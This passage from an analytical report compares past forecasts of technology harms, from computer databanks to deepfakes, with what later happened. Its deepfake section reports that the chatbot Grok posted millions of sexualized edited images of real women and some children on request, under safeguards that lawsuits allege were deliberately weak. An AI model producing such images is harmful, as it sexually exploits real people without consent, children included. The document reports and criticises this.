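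The tournaments don't show that AI would be good at this, though. Four months is a short horizon, and forecasts about a technology's distant future have a much patchier record. Metaculus instructs its own bots to describe how an event could happen and how it could fail to happen, in effect writing two tiny scenarios, before giving a number. It also reminds them that the world usually changes slowly, so they should lean toward things staying as they are. Following that advice would have won the 2018 bet, but it is poor advice for forecasting a harm that is about to spread. The bots also get much of their information from news searches, and biased scoring of job applicants seldom makes the news.

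Developers mostly need conditional forecasts, such as how much fraud would fall if a voice-cloning website made speakers read out a random sentence. Alexander lists conditional forecasting among the things that AI forecasters have yet to prove they can do. Such forecasts are hard to score because the website either adds the check or doesn't, so the forecast for the other case can't be checked against what happened.

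### What a probability leaves out

Two harms can be equally likely but differ greatly in severity. The Brier score doesn't account for this, so a forecaster gets the same penalty for missing a prank as for missing a suicide. Assessors can multiply each probability by a severity rating, but someone has to supply the ratings. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has a model for judging the harm that false claims do. Without such a guide, people's ratings may barely agree, as happened with the raters who tested Farsight's lists of harms. When to act depends on the consequences of acting and of waiting, as well as on the probability of harm.

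Totals also don't show who is hurt. A fraud that takes £1 from a million people and one that takes £50,000 from each of 20 pensioners cost the same, but few people would call them equally bad. The delegates in London tended to rate crimes against individuals below crimes that could reach many people. They put AI-assisted stalking near the bottom, and the organizers explained that this was because each case involves one victim, not because it does little damage. By the same reasoning, a fake nude that thirty classmates see would rank low, and it would never come near 2 million views. The organizers' description of fake audio and video doesn't mention fake nudes.

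Some harms, such as the liar's dividend that also worried the delegates, have no good criterion for settling a forecast. The Daily Beast reports that in July 2024 Republicans claimed a phone call from Joe Biden to Kamala Harris was AI-generated, citing an unreliable detector. A forecaster could have asked in advance whether a party would make such a claim that summer, and the answer would have been yes. But that answer wouldn't show how many people found it harder to believe the next recording they heard.

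## How forecasts about earlier technologies turned out

People who forecast earlier technologies seldom gave probabilities, so researchers can rarely calculate Brier scores and instead count how many forecasts came true. For forecasts made more than ten years ahead, their estimates of that share range from 14% to 76%, partly because they disagree about what counts as a success.

### What researchers accepted as a success

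*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) assessed forecasts that gave a year for some technical event. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 would succeed if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, even though the rule gives longer forecasts more room for error. A twenty-year forecast gets a twelve-year window, compared with three years for a five-year forecast.

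Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend in measured data, gave the most accurate forecasts. But events forecast by experts were the most likely to happen eventually, so experts seem to be better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

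Many forecasts are never scored. Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, prepared a larger follow-up for the US Department of Defense in 2012. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, set aside 187 that were too vague or incomplete to assess, and was able to check 1,055 of the rest against later evidence.

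In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast from 1, a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, an absurd one. He counted an average of 2 or better as accurate. An innovation that might still arrive scored 3, so it counted as a miss. The experts gave good grades to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and computers throughout business, and their worst grades to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 45% of all the forecasts were accurate, compared with about 80% of those in computing and communication and under 50% in other fields.

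Kahn and Wiener had been far more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points to a shorter list in the same book, of innovations that they considered less likely. They called these even bets, "give or take a factor of five", which means chances of between about 17% and 83%. Their 100 main forecasts must therefore have seemed more than 83% likely to them. If they had given each one a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score would be

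$$0.45 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.55 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.45$$

Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser cautions that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and that it is hard to tell how difficult they were because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list.

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got the best result. They collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them a novel, and had ten US Army scientists grade them from 0 to 1. The forecasts averaged 0.76 overall, 0.87 for gathering and processing information, and 0.65 for weapons, armor and vehicles.

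This method was much more lenient than Fye's. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or started using it, even experimentally. A forecast could therefore count as true even if the weapon had arrived in 2001 or no army had bought it. Kott and Perconti also left out vague statements, removed the forecasters' caveats and gave partial credit. They worked for the Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that long-range forecasts are useful.

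They acknowledge that they did not count technologies that nobody had forecast. This omission matters more for ethics than for weapons procurement, because a forecaster could score 100% by their method and still miss every harm that occurred.

### Why effects are harder to forecast than devices

These studies mostly graded forecasts of devices, and the best evidence on forecasts of social effects is much older. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened afterwards. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions of a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and specialists in a field did no better than anyone else. O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that accuracy in Wise's study ranged from 18% for housing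 to 78% in the field with the most accurate predictions.

Albright suspects that the computing forecasts of 1967 did well because computers were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable, so forecasters had a trend to extend. They had no similar trend for political trust or teenage unhappiness. Also, under a rule like Kott and Perconti's, a forecast of a device is correct if the device works once in one laboratory, while a social effect requires many people to buy the device, use it as expected and not adjust to it.

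In 1968 J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, expected people to send pictures and text almost as widely as they made telephone calls. He was right about this, but he admitted, "What all this will do to the world I cannot guess." The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) quotes him from the historian Jill Lepore's review of a book of such forecasts. Lepore found that most of the machines in the book had very different consequences from those its contributors anticipated.

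### Computer databanks

Pierce's fellow contributor Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist, forecast that by 2018 it would be cheaper to store information in a computer than on paper. He correctly expected tax, social security and census records to move into computers.

In 1965 a committee of social scientists proposed that the US government create a national data center to hold its statistical records. Witnesses at congressional hearings in 1966 warned that the center could be used to compile a dossier on every citizen, and Congress never funded it. The Privacy Act of 1974 later gave people the right to see and correct the records that federal agencies kept on them, and limited how agencies could share those records.

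That was quick by the standards of the Collingridge dilemma, but the law addressed the harm people had pictured, a government with one big computer. Apart from credit bureaus, which Congress had regulated in 1970, most companies could still collect what they liked. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission reported that a single data broker, a firm that trades in personal information, had 3,000 categories of data for nearly every US consumer. The fear of the government was also reasonable. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting the telephone records of millions of Americans from telephone companies, which it could do without a national data center.

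### Genetic discrimination

The American funders of the Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, set aside 3 to 5% of their budgets for research on ethical, legal and social issues. One of the main worries was that insurers and employers would turn away healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease. This worry had a precedent, because the US Air Force Academy had barred healthy carriers of the sickle cell trait until 1981.

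Members of Congress introduced the first version of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act in 1995, but it did not become law until 2008, five years after the Human Genome Project ended. The law covers health insurance and employers with at least 15 workers, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

It is hard to tell whether the warning got the size of the danger right. Researchers who looked for cases in US health insurance around 2000 found almost no well-documented ones. The best-known case involving an employer is that of Burlington Northern Santa Fe, a railroad that secretly ran genetic tests on workers with hand injuries and paid $2.2 million to settle in 2002. Since the law took effect, workers have filed a few hundred complaints under it in a typical year, out of tens of thousands of discrimination complaints of all kinds. The small number could mean that the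 law works, that the danger was always small, or that people don't know when an employer has used their genes against them.

Life insurers in Australia could legally use genetic test results. Researchers documented people whom insurers had refused or charged more, and in 2024 the government announced a ban. This suggests the forecast was right about what insurers would do if the law allowed it, but it doesn't show how many Americans the 2008 law protected.

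The American debate focused more on insurers and employers than on what relatives could reveal about each other. In 2018 Californian police identified a serial killer by comparing crime-scene DNA with profiles that his distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy website. The relatives had not agreed to help search for anyone, though many people would call the result a benefit. In 2023 hackers took information about 6.9 million customers from the testing company 23andMe, mostly through a feature that connects people with their genetic relatives.

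### Nanotechnology

Both promoters and critics of nanotechnology, the field whose ethicists Nordmann accused of chasing fantasies, expected a revolution. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could copy themselves, and warned that they might consume the living world. Nobody has built such a machine, but manufacturers have used nanomaterials to improve familiar kinds of products, including sunscreens, coatings and the COVID-19 vaccines.

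In 2001 officials at the US National Science Foundation forecast a $1 trillion market for nanotechnology by 2015. They gave a number and a date but did not specify which sales would count. Market researchers put the total above $1 trillion as early as 2013 by counting the full price of any product containing a nanomaterial, which could include a whole car because of its coating. The nanomaterials alone were worth a tiny fraction of that.

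The most useful warning about nanotechnology came in 2008, when researchers reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused inflammation like that from asbestos fibers. The researchers could say who would be at risk, mainly workers who breathed in the dust, and factory operators already knew how to use ventilation and masks.

### Edited photographs

Adobe released Photoshop in 1990. That year the critic Fred Ritchin warned in his book *In Our Own Image* that digital editing would undermine public trust in photographs. His fear seemed to come true in 1994, when *Time* darkened a police photograph of O. J. Simpson for its cover while *Newsweek* printed the same picture unaltered.

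Newspapers and news agencies responded by writing and enforcing rules on photo editing. In 2006 Reuters withdrew all 920 of a freelance photographer's pictures after discovering that he had added smoke to one of Beirut. The forecast may therefore have helped prevent some of the harm it described.

That can't be the whole explanation, though, because people have gone on trusting pictures on the internet, where nobody enforces such rules. Since 2011, a doctored photograph of a shark swimming along a flooded road has repeatedly fooled people after storms. Many viewers still believe too much, the opposite of what Ritchin and others expected.

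People debating truth also said little about advertising, where retouching soon became routine. The victims there were girls and women who compared themselves with bodies that did not exist, rather than deceived voters. Feminist critics had complained about idealized women in advertisements since the 1970s, before software made retouching easy, so the warning was available from outside the debate. France began to require a label on advertisements with digitally slimmed models in 2017, 27 years after Photoshop appeared.

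### Filter bubbles and targeted advertising

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalized websites would increasingly show people what they already agreed with. He was right about the mechanism, but its effect on politics seems smaller than many readers feared. Facebook researchers reported in 2015 that the site's ranking of posts removed 5 to 8% of the news that ran against a user's politics, and that people's choice of friends removed much more. Around the 2020 US election, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, working with Meta, cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of some 23,000 users. After three months, the users' political attitudes had not measurably changed.

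Three months may be too short to detect an effect, and an experiment on some users can't show what would have happened if everyone's feed had been different for a decade. But the result is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the warning. The same ranking systems also caused a different harm by spreading inflammatory posts widely. In 2018 the head of a UN investigation said social media had played a determining role in the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

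Targeted political advertising has a similar record. By the early 2010s, scholars were warning that campaigns would use personal data to send each voter a different message. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, is unlikely to have swung elections, though many people concluded that it had after newspapers reported in 2018 that it had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, two political scientists, combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact in American general elections and found that the average effect on whom people voted for was about zero. Later experiments suggest that tailoring a message can help a little. The invasion of privacy was real, and US regulators fined Facebook $5 billion for its handling of user data.

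The public argument about elections drew attention away from a more clear-cut harm, discriminatory advertising. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica bought a housing advertisement on Facebook that excluded people whom the site had classed as having an African American, Asian American or Hispanic "affinity". Facebook approved it within minutes. The excluded people would not have known that the apartment was available.

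### What ETICA listed in 2011

The European project ETICA, which pooled other people's forecasts, looked 10 to 15 years ahead, so its time was up between 2021 and 2026. Its team named eleven technologies:

- affective computing (machines that detect or imitate emotions)
- ambient intelligence (computers built into everyday surroundings)
- artificial intelligence
- bioelectronics
- cloud computing
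- the future internet
- human-machine symbiosis
- neuroelectronics
- quantum computing
- robotics
- virtual and augmented reality

Cloud computing and artificial intelligence have spread almost everywhere, though companies were already selling cloud services in 2011. Quantum computers are still mainly research machines. Some other entries, such as human-machine symbiosis, are so broad that a judge could score them as right or wrong.

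Affective computing was a good subject for a forecast. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned most uses of emotion recognition software in workplaces and schools, partly because lawmakers considered it unreliable.

ETICA's ethical findings are harder to score than its technology forecasts. The team raised issues such as privacy, autonomy and liability for one technology after another. All of these issues have since caused problems, but they would have for almost any list of computer products, and the team did not say how serious the problems would be or when to expect them.

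### An office for early warning

ETICA ended when its grant ran out. The United States had already tried a permanent institution, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972 to give it "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, legislators wanted their own experts because they were relying on executive branch scientists to judge executive branch projects. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, supervised the office. It set out options without recommending one, and produced about 750 publications before Congress closed it in 1995.

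OTA studied some of the harms described above. Its surveys of large employers, published in 1983 and 1990, found that very few were testing workers' genes. In 1986 it reported on how federal agencies were comparing their computer records to find fraud, a practice Congress regulated two years later. Unlike the forecasts, these reports gave legislators a measurement of how far the feared practices had already spread.

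Its critics had several complaints:

- **Speed.** A report could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that too many arrived well after the decisions.
- **Bias.** Conservatives accused some of the staff of trying to discredit President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. Rush Holt, a physicist and later a congressman, replied that OTA had seen that the technology wouldn't work as claimed and said so.
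- **Duplication.** Ron Packard, who led the House subcommittee that cut the funding, argued that other congressional agencies could do the work.
- **Social effects.** A report for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, found that OTA was inconsistent in identifying ethical and social implications. It also faulted the office for overlooking harms that arise when separate technologies interact, and for failing to draw on the views of ordinary people.

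The complaint about speed is the most serious for an early-warning office. OTA could start an assessment only if a committee chair or its own board asked for one, or if its director consulted the board. Committee chairs tend to ask about bills already in front of them, when it is too late for an early warning. The complaint about social effects also matters, because Wise's results suggest that social effects are the hardest to forecast.

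Defenders of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had good evidence of its quality. Even the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that attacked the missile report, thought in 1984 that OTA checked its work as carefully as similar agencies did. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reports that governments abroad widely imitated the office. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, took over some of OTA's work but produced only 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019.

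### Counting false alarms

People who act on early warnings will sometimes act on false ones. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on how authorities responded to warnings about health and the environment. The first, in 2001, had 14 case studies, including asbestos and mad cow disease. In most cases in both volumes, someone gave a warning and the authorities did nothing. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *More late lessons from early warnings* gives some of the reasons. Some companies hid or ignored evidence to protect their profits, and some scientists played down risks under pressure from interested parties.

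These volumes can't show how often warnings are right, because the editors chose cases in which the warning had been right. For the first volume, they asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the second, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts for *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collecting 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They accepted a case only if regulators had acted and later evidence showed, with "high confidence", that the risk did not exist.

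Only four cases qualified:

- In 1971 the US government had farmers plant extra corn against a leaf disease that did not return.
- In 1976 it tried to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu.
- In 1977 it required a health warning on the sweetener saccharin.
- It was slow to allow food producers to kill germs with radiation.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, and the evidence for another third was still uncertain. In most of the rest, regulators had never acted on the alarm, or critics had left out a second risk.

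The swine flu case shows how a reasonable forecast can go wrong. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. Officials believed every new strain had led to a major epidemic. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of a pandemic were clearer, but senior officials feared distribution would then take too long. About 40 million people received the vaccine, the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. The adviser's proposal would have let officials vaccinate people later if needed, at much lower risk.

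Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. The Scientific Alliance, in a critique on the Cambridge Network website, objects that their definition makes false alarms almost impossible to find. The definition is indeed narrow. In 1998 a small study suggested that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but British vaccination rates fell in the meantime. Hansen and Tickner don't count this case among their four false alarms because no government restricted the vaccine. (The Scientific Alliance says that they listed it as undecided, but they put it under alarms that did not lead to regulation.) The definition suits a question about regulators, but for judging forecasters, the MMR scare was plainly a harmful false alarm.

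The 88 cases also come from critics' lists, so four out of 88 is not the error rate of warnings. The cases are better evidence of the critics' own errors, since the critics had called roughly 30 real risks imaginary.

### Which harms people foresaw

The table shows how the historical cases score on the four questions. The cases are famous ones rather than a random sample, and some of the scores are debatable.

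| Case | Named in advance? | Form and victims right? | Size and timing right? | Action in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer databanks | Yes | Partly: right about the state, less so about companies | Right about storage; no figures for the harm | Yes for government, mostly no for companies |
| Genetic discrimination | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Partly: the US law left out life insurance |
| Nanotechnology | Yes | Right about dust, wrong about self-copying machines | Far too large | Partly |
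| Edited photographs | Yes | Partly: missed retouched bodies | Loss of trust far too large | Yes in newsrooms, late in advertising |
| Filter bubbles | Yes | Partly: missed the spread of inflammatory posts | Probably too large | No |
| Targeted advertising | Yes | Right about privacy, late on housing | Power over voters too large | No |
| ETICA's list | Yes, broadly | Seldom specific enough to tell | Not attempted | Unclear |

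Forecasters did best when they could name an organization that could use the new technology to do something it already wanted to do. Insurers had long wanted to avoid customers who would cost them money, and governments had long kept files on people. Forecasters also did well when a new material resembled one that had already hurt people, as nanotubes resembled asbestos.

Forecasters did worst with harms to public belief. They expected people to stop trusting photographs, retreat into political bubbles or vote as advertisements told them to, and all three effects now look smaller than they warned. They had to estimate how millions of people would react, and they tended to assume that the audience would be passive.

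Forecasts about earlier technologies also tended to miss harms from routine commercial use. Retouching models' thighs in photos, selling shopping histories and hiding apartment listings from Black renters were all profitable, and each was legal or easily overlooked. These practices mostly hurt young women, consumers and minority tenants, who had little part in the expert debates about truth and democracy.

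## Deepfake forecasts compared with events

In November 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" opened a forum for people who put famous women's faces into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but people kept using the name for the technology. Scholars who forecast the effects of deepfakes in 2018 could therefore already see one harm. Much of the debate over the next two years was about other harms, usually to elections.

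### What forecasters expected

The widest-ranging early forecast was *Deep Fakes*, an article that two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), circulated as a draft in July 2018. They argued that governments can keep nuclear weapons scarce because plutonium is hard to get, but that making deepfakes mainly takes knowledge, so the tools would spread to anyone who wanted them. They expected people to use fakes against business rivals and former lovers, and thought most victims of fake sex videos would be women, as with cyberstalking. They also expected fake recordings to make false kidnapping claims more convincing. They warned that somebody would release a fake just before an election, leaving the victim no time to refute it, and that such fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". The article also introduced the term "liar's dividend".

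Diakopoulos and Johnson (2019), in *Anticipating and Addressing the Ethical Implications of Deepfakes*, wrote eight scenarios about the 2020 US presidential election. They had published seven scenarios in June 2019 in Nieman Lab's *How could deepfakes impact the 2020 U.S. elections?* They varied who made the fake, the medium, the timing and the intended effect on voters. They wanted the scenarios to be plausible and asked readers what could make them less probable, so a scenario that never came true isn't a mistake, but it is still worth checking whether the scenarios involved the right kinds of people doing the right kinds of things.

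Bateman (2020), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media in the Financial System*, wrote ten scenarios for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, after it convened more than thirty experts. He started each one from an existing crime and asked whether a deepfake would work better than the criminal's usual method. He often thought it wouldn't. For example, scammers who pose as a grandchild in trouble call thousands of pensioners, and cloning a voice for each would take too long. But he expected criminals who research their targets to take up voice cloning. He did not think deepfakes could destabilize the financial system of a healthy economy.

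Hwang wrote *Deepfakes* (2020), a forecast for NATO's strategic communications center in Riga, two years after winning his bet about the midterms. He thought the threat was narrower than most people feared. He argued that engineers can train detection software on the thousands of fakes that a popular tool leaves online, so the most common fakes become the easiest to catch. He saw more danger in a few fakes that a well-funded group made with its own software and saved for a crucial moment.

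None of these forecasters gave a probability, so their forecasts cannot be given Brier scores, and only Diakopoulos and Johnson tied their work to a date. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether they predicted the right forms of harm and the right victims.

### Sexual images of women and children

Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold detection software, made the best early count. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), published that September, reported 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 the previous December. About 96% were pornographic, and every person depicted on the five pornographic sites Deeptrace examined was a woman. The company had a commercial reason to find many deepfakes, but no obvious reason to overstate the share that was pornographic.

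The count covered only videos on public, English-language websites, so it missed fakes that people shared privately. In the pornographic fakes it included, 99% of the women were entertainers, and a reader could have concluded that ordinary girls had little to fear. Chesney and Citron had already described a man who made a fake sex video of a girl he knew from high school, using about 380 pictures from her social media accounts. By 2020 a single photograph was enough, and Bateman pointed out that blackmailers could now automate fake pornography on a mass scale.

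Schoolchildren were early users too. In September 2023 more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys they knew had used an app to make fake nudes of them. The next month, girls at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reported the same thing. In 2024 South Koreans discovered chat groups where people traded sexual fakes of pupils and teachers, sorted by school. About four in five of the suspects South Korean police identified that year were teenagers.

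The best evidence of scale comes from household surveys in 11 countries, with about 1,000 children aged 12 to 17 in each. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimates from these surveys that at least 1.2 million children had sexual deepfakes made of them in a year. In some of the countries, it was 1 in 25 children. That is roughly 40 in a sample of 1,000, so with sampling error alone, the true share could be anywhere from under 3% to over 5%. The figure is probably too low, because some children are too ashamed to tell an interviewer and others don't know that a picture exists.

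In late December 2025, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, found that its chatbot Grok would edit photographs to undress the people in them. If a user replied to a woman's picture with a request, Grok would post the altered version publicly. Requests surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), published in the *New York Times*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

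Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

- Conger and colleagues had two AI models sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They put the number of sexualized images of women at 1.8 million or more.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. It estimated about 3 million, including images of men and children.
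- Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 an hour over one day. At that rate nine days would produce 1.4 million.

The estimates are reasonably consistent, given that each group used different criteria for what to count. The nonprofit, for example, included images of people in swimwear. No group established how many different people appeared in the images or how many had consented.

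The most widely repeated figure, 23,000 sexualized images of children, is an estimate scaled up from 101 such images in the nonprofit's sample to the 4.6 million images that Grok posted over the eleven days. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and the nonprofit's definition was broad enough to include pictures that may not be illegal.

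X limited image-making to paying users on January 8 and, the following week, barred requests for real people in revealing clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sampled images of children were still online on January 15. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting the fakes. Dupré's *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (2026) describes lawsuits, filed in November, in which Oregon and Virginia allege that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. In another case, three Tennessee teenagers are suing after abusers used school yearbook and homecoming photographs.

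European Union law requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce risks like this. Vergnolle found that X's three annual reports never assessed Grok, although X had built the chatbot into the site, and that one of them rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". The reports treated child protection mostly as a matter of keeping minors off parts of the platform. X failed at deciding what counts as part of the system, which Katzman and colleagues think is the step teams neglect most.

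The forecasters did better here. Chesney and Citron named the harm and its main victims, and Bateman described the technique. They did not foresee how many of the makers would be children, and nobody estimated the numbers. Hwang's reasoning about detection did not help, but he was writing about propaganda, so this shouldn't count much against him. Grok's pictures appeared on its own account, so everyone could see that it had made them, but the women still suffered.

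### Fraud and blackmail

In Bateman's main example of payment fraud, from 2019, criminals phoned the head of a British company in what sounded like the voice of his German boss, and he sent them $243,000. The account came from the company's insurer, and Bateman wrote only that the criminals had "apparently" used voice cloning, since a good mimic could have done the same.

He also expected criminals to move on to live video calls. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video meeting in which the chief financial officer and several colleagues were fakes. Police thought the criminals had prepared the video beforehand. Later that year a caller imitated the chief executive of Ferrari, and the manager who took the call stopped him by asking which book the chief executive had just recommended.

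A later case also closely matches the false kidnapping that Chesney and Citron imagined. In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a Senate committee that she had heard her daughter sobbing on the phone while a man demanded a ransom. Her daughter was safe. But nobody recorded the call, so it remains unclear whether the voice was a clone.

Chesney and Citron forecast blackmail more accurately than Bateman, who doubted that large numbers of criminals would switch to deepfakes, since bluffing was already profitable. In June 2023 the FBI warned that blackmailers were turning ordinary photographs from social media into sexual images. In 2025 a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky died by suicide after someone demanded $3,000 over an AI-made nude of him. Boys are frequent targets of sexual blackmail for money, so a forecaster who expected the victims of sexual fakes to be female would have overlooked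 them.

Bateman's scenarios barely covered fake celebrity advertisements, one of the most visible frauds of recent years. In 2023, for example, a deepfake of Martin Lewis, a British consumer journalist, urged Facebook users to invest in a scheme supposedly backed by Musk. Bateman divided his scenarios into private messages to individuals and public fakes aimed at companies, markets or regulators. Advertisements like this fit neither group because they are public but rob individuals. His forecast about markets has held up better. When a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread in May 2023, American share prices dipped for a few minutes and recovered.

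Official figures show that impersonation fraud has grown, but not how much of it involves AI:

| Type of fraud (US) | Reported losses, 2019 | Reported losses, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Imposter scams reported to the Federal Trade Commission | $667 million | $2.95 billion |
| Fake payment requests to businesses, reported to the FBI | $1.7 billion | $2.8 billion |

Both agencies rely on victims to come forward, and many don't. A victim usually can't tell a cloned voice from a skilled impersonator. Much of the growth came from scams that need no voice, such as fake text messages from a bank. The best-documented deepfake cases belong in the second row, which grew far more slowly than the first. That fits Bateman's view that deepfakes would add to ordinary fraud without replacing it. However, his doubts about mass use depended on cloning being slow and laborious, and it has since become quick and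 cheap.

### Elections

No deepfake is known to have played a significant part in the 2020 campaign that Diakopoulos and Johnson wrote about. Most events that resemble their scenarios happened in 2023 or later. The table compares the seven scenarios in Nieman Lab with the closest cases.

| Actor in the scenario | Medium | Target | Did something similar happen? | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
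| Veterans' group | Video with an invented combat scene, praising Seth Moulton | Democratic primary voters | Partly: supporters made pictures of Donald Trump among Black voters (2024) | None measured |
| Trump campaign staff | Secretly posted video of Elizabeth Warren insulting white men | Trump's base, three days before the vote | Partly: a Republican committee openly published a fake of Senator Chuck Schumer (2025) | None measured |
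| Conservative campaign group | Video of men claiming affairs with Pete Buttigieg | Evangelical voters | Closely: a man in a video falsely accused Tim Walz of abuse (2024); US officials blamed Russia | None measured |
| Far-right group | Emailed video of Al Sharpton with false polling places | Black voters in three states | Closely: a cloned Joe Biden told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote (2024) | None measured; Biden won |
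| Rival Democrat | Leaked audio of Bernie Sanders insulting Iowans | Primary voters | Closely: anonymous fake audio of Paul Vallas, a candidate for mayor of Chicago (2023) | None measured; Vallas led that round |
| Foreign power | Texts threatening to release fake sexual pictures of the recipient | Voters in swing states | Only without fakes: Iran emailed threats to Democrats (2020) | None measured |
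| Trump campaign | Audio of a debate moderator passing questions to Biden's team | Trust in the debates | Only without AI: an unverified affidavit accused ABC of helping Kamala Harris (2024) | None measured |

Diakopoulos and Johnson were good at imagining what a fake would show and how it would reach people, but less good at guessing who would make it. They expected campaign staff to be behind several of the fakes, but the known cases mostly came from anonymous accounts, foreign governments and freelancers. Two of their plots also happened without any AI, because an email or a typed document was enough.

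The result of Slovakia's September 2023 election is consistent with a deepfake having had a large effect or none, although people cite it more often than any other case as proof that deepfakes can swing an election. Two days before the vote, someone posted audio in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to talk with a journalist about buying votes. Slovak law restricts campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made the clip harder to answer. The timing almost exactly matches the narrow window that Chesney and Citron described. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's by about five points. But most earlier polls had shown a close race or a small lead for Fico, many Slovaks already distrusted the press and the voting system, and nobody surveyed voters who had heard the clip.

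Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats received a call in which Biden's cloned voice urged them to save their votes for November. A political consultant named Steve Kramer had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Kramer, who had done work for one of Biden's rivals, said he wanted to show how dangerous AI was. The government fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

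The fake in the Irish presidential election of October 2025 was technically more ambitious. Days before the vote, a fake news bulletin imitating the national broadcaster RTÉ showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Facebook removed it within hours, Connolly denounced it, and she won with 63% of first-preference votes. Her lead was so large that the case provides little evidence about how a similar fake would affect a close race.

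In December 2024, Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists who expect new technologies to spread slowly, reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected that year. Half were not meant to deceive anyone. Venezuelan journalists, for instance, used AI newsreaders so that the government couldn't identify and arrest them. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that fakes similar to the other half could have been made cheaply without AI, by hiring an impersonator or editing a photograph. These cost estimates are their own judgment, and the list probably misses many fakes that spread in private messages, since it contains only those that reporters noticed. The list also doesn't show how many voters changed their minds.

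In an experiment, Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger presented several thousand Americans with an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, either as a deepfake video or as audio or text. The video fooled many people, but no more often than the audio or text did.

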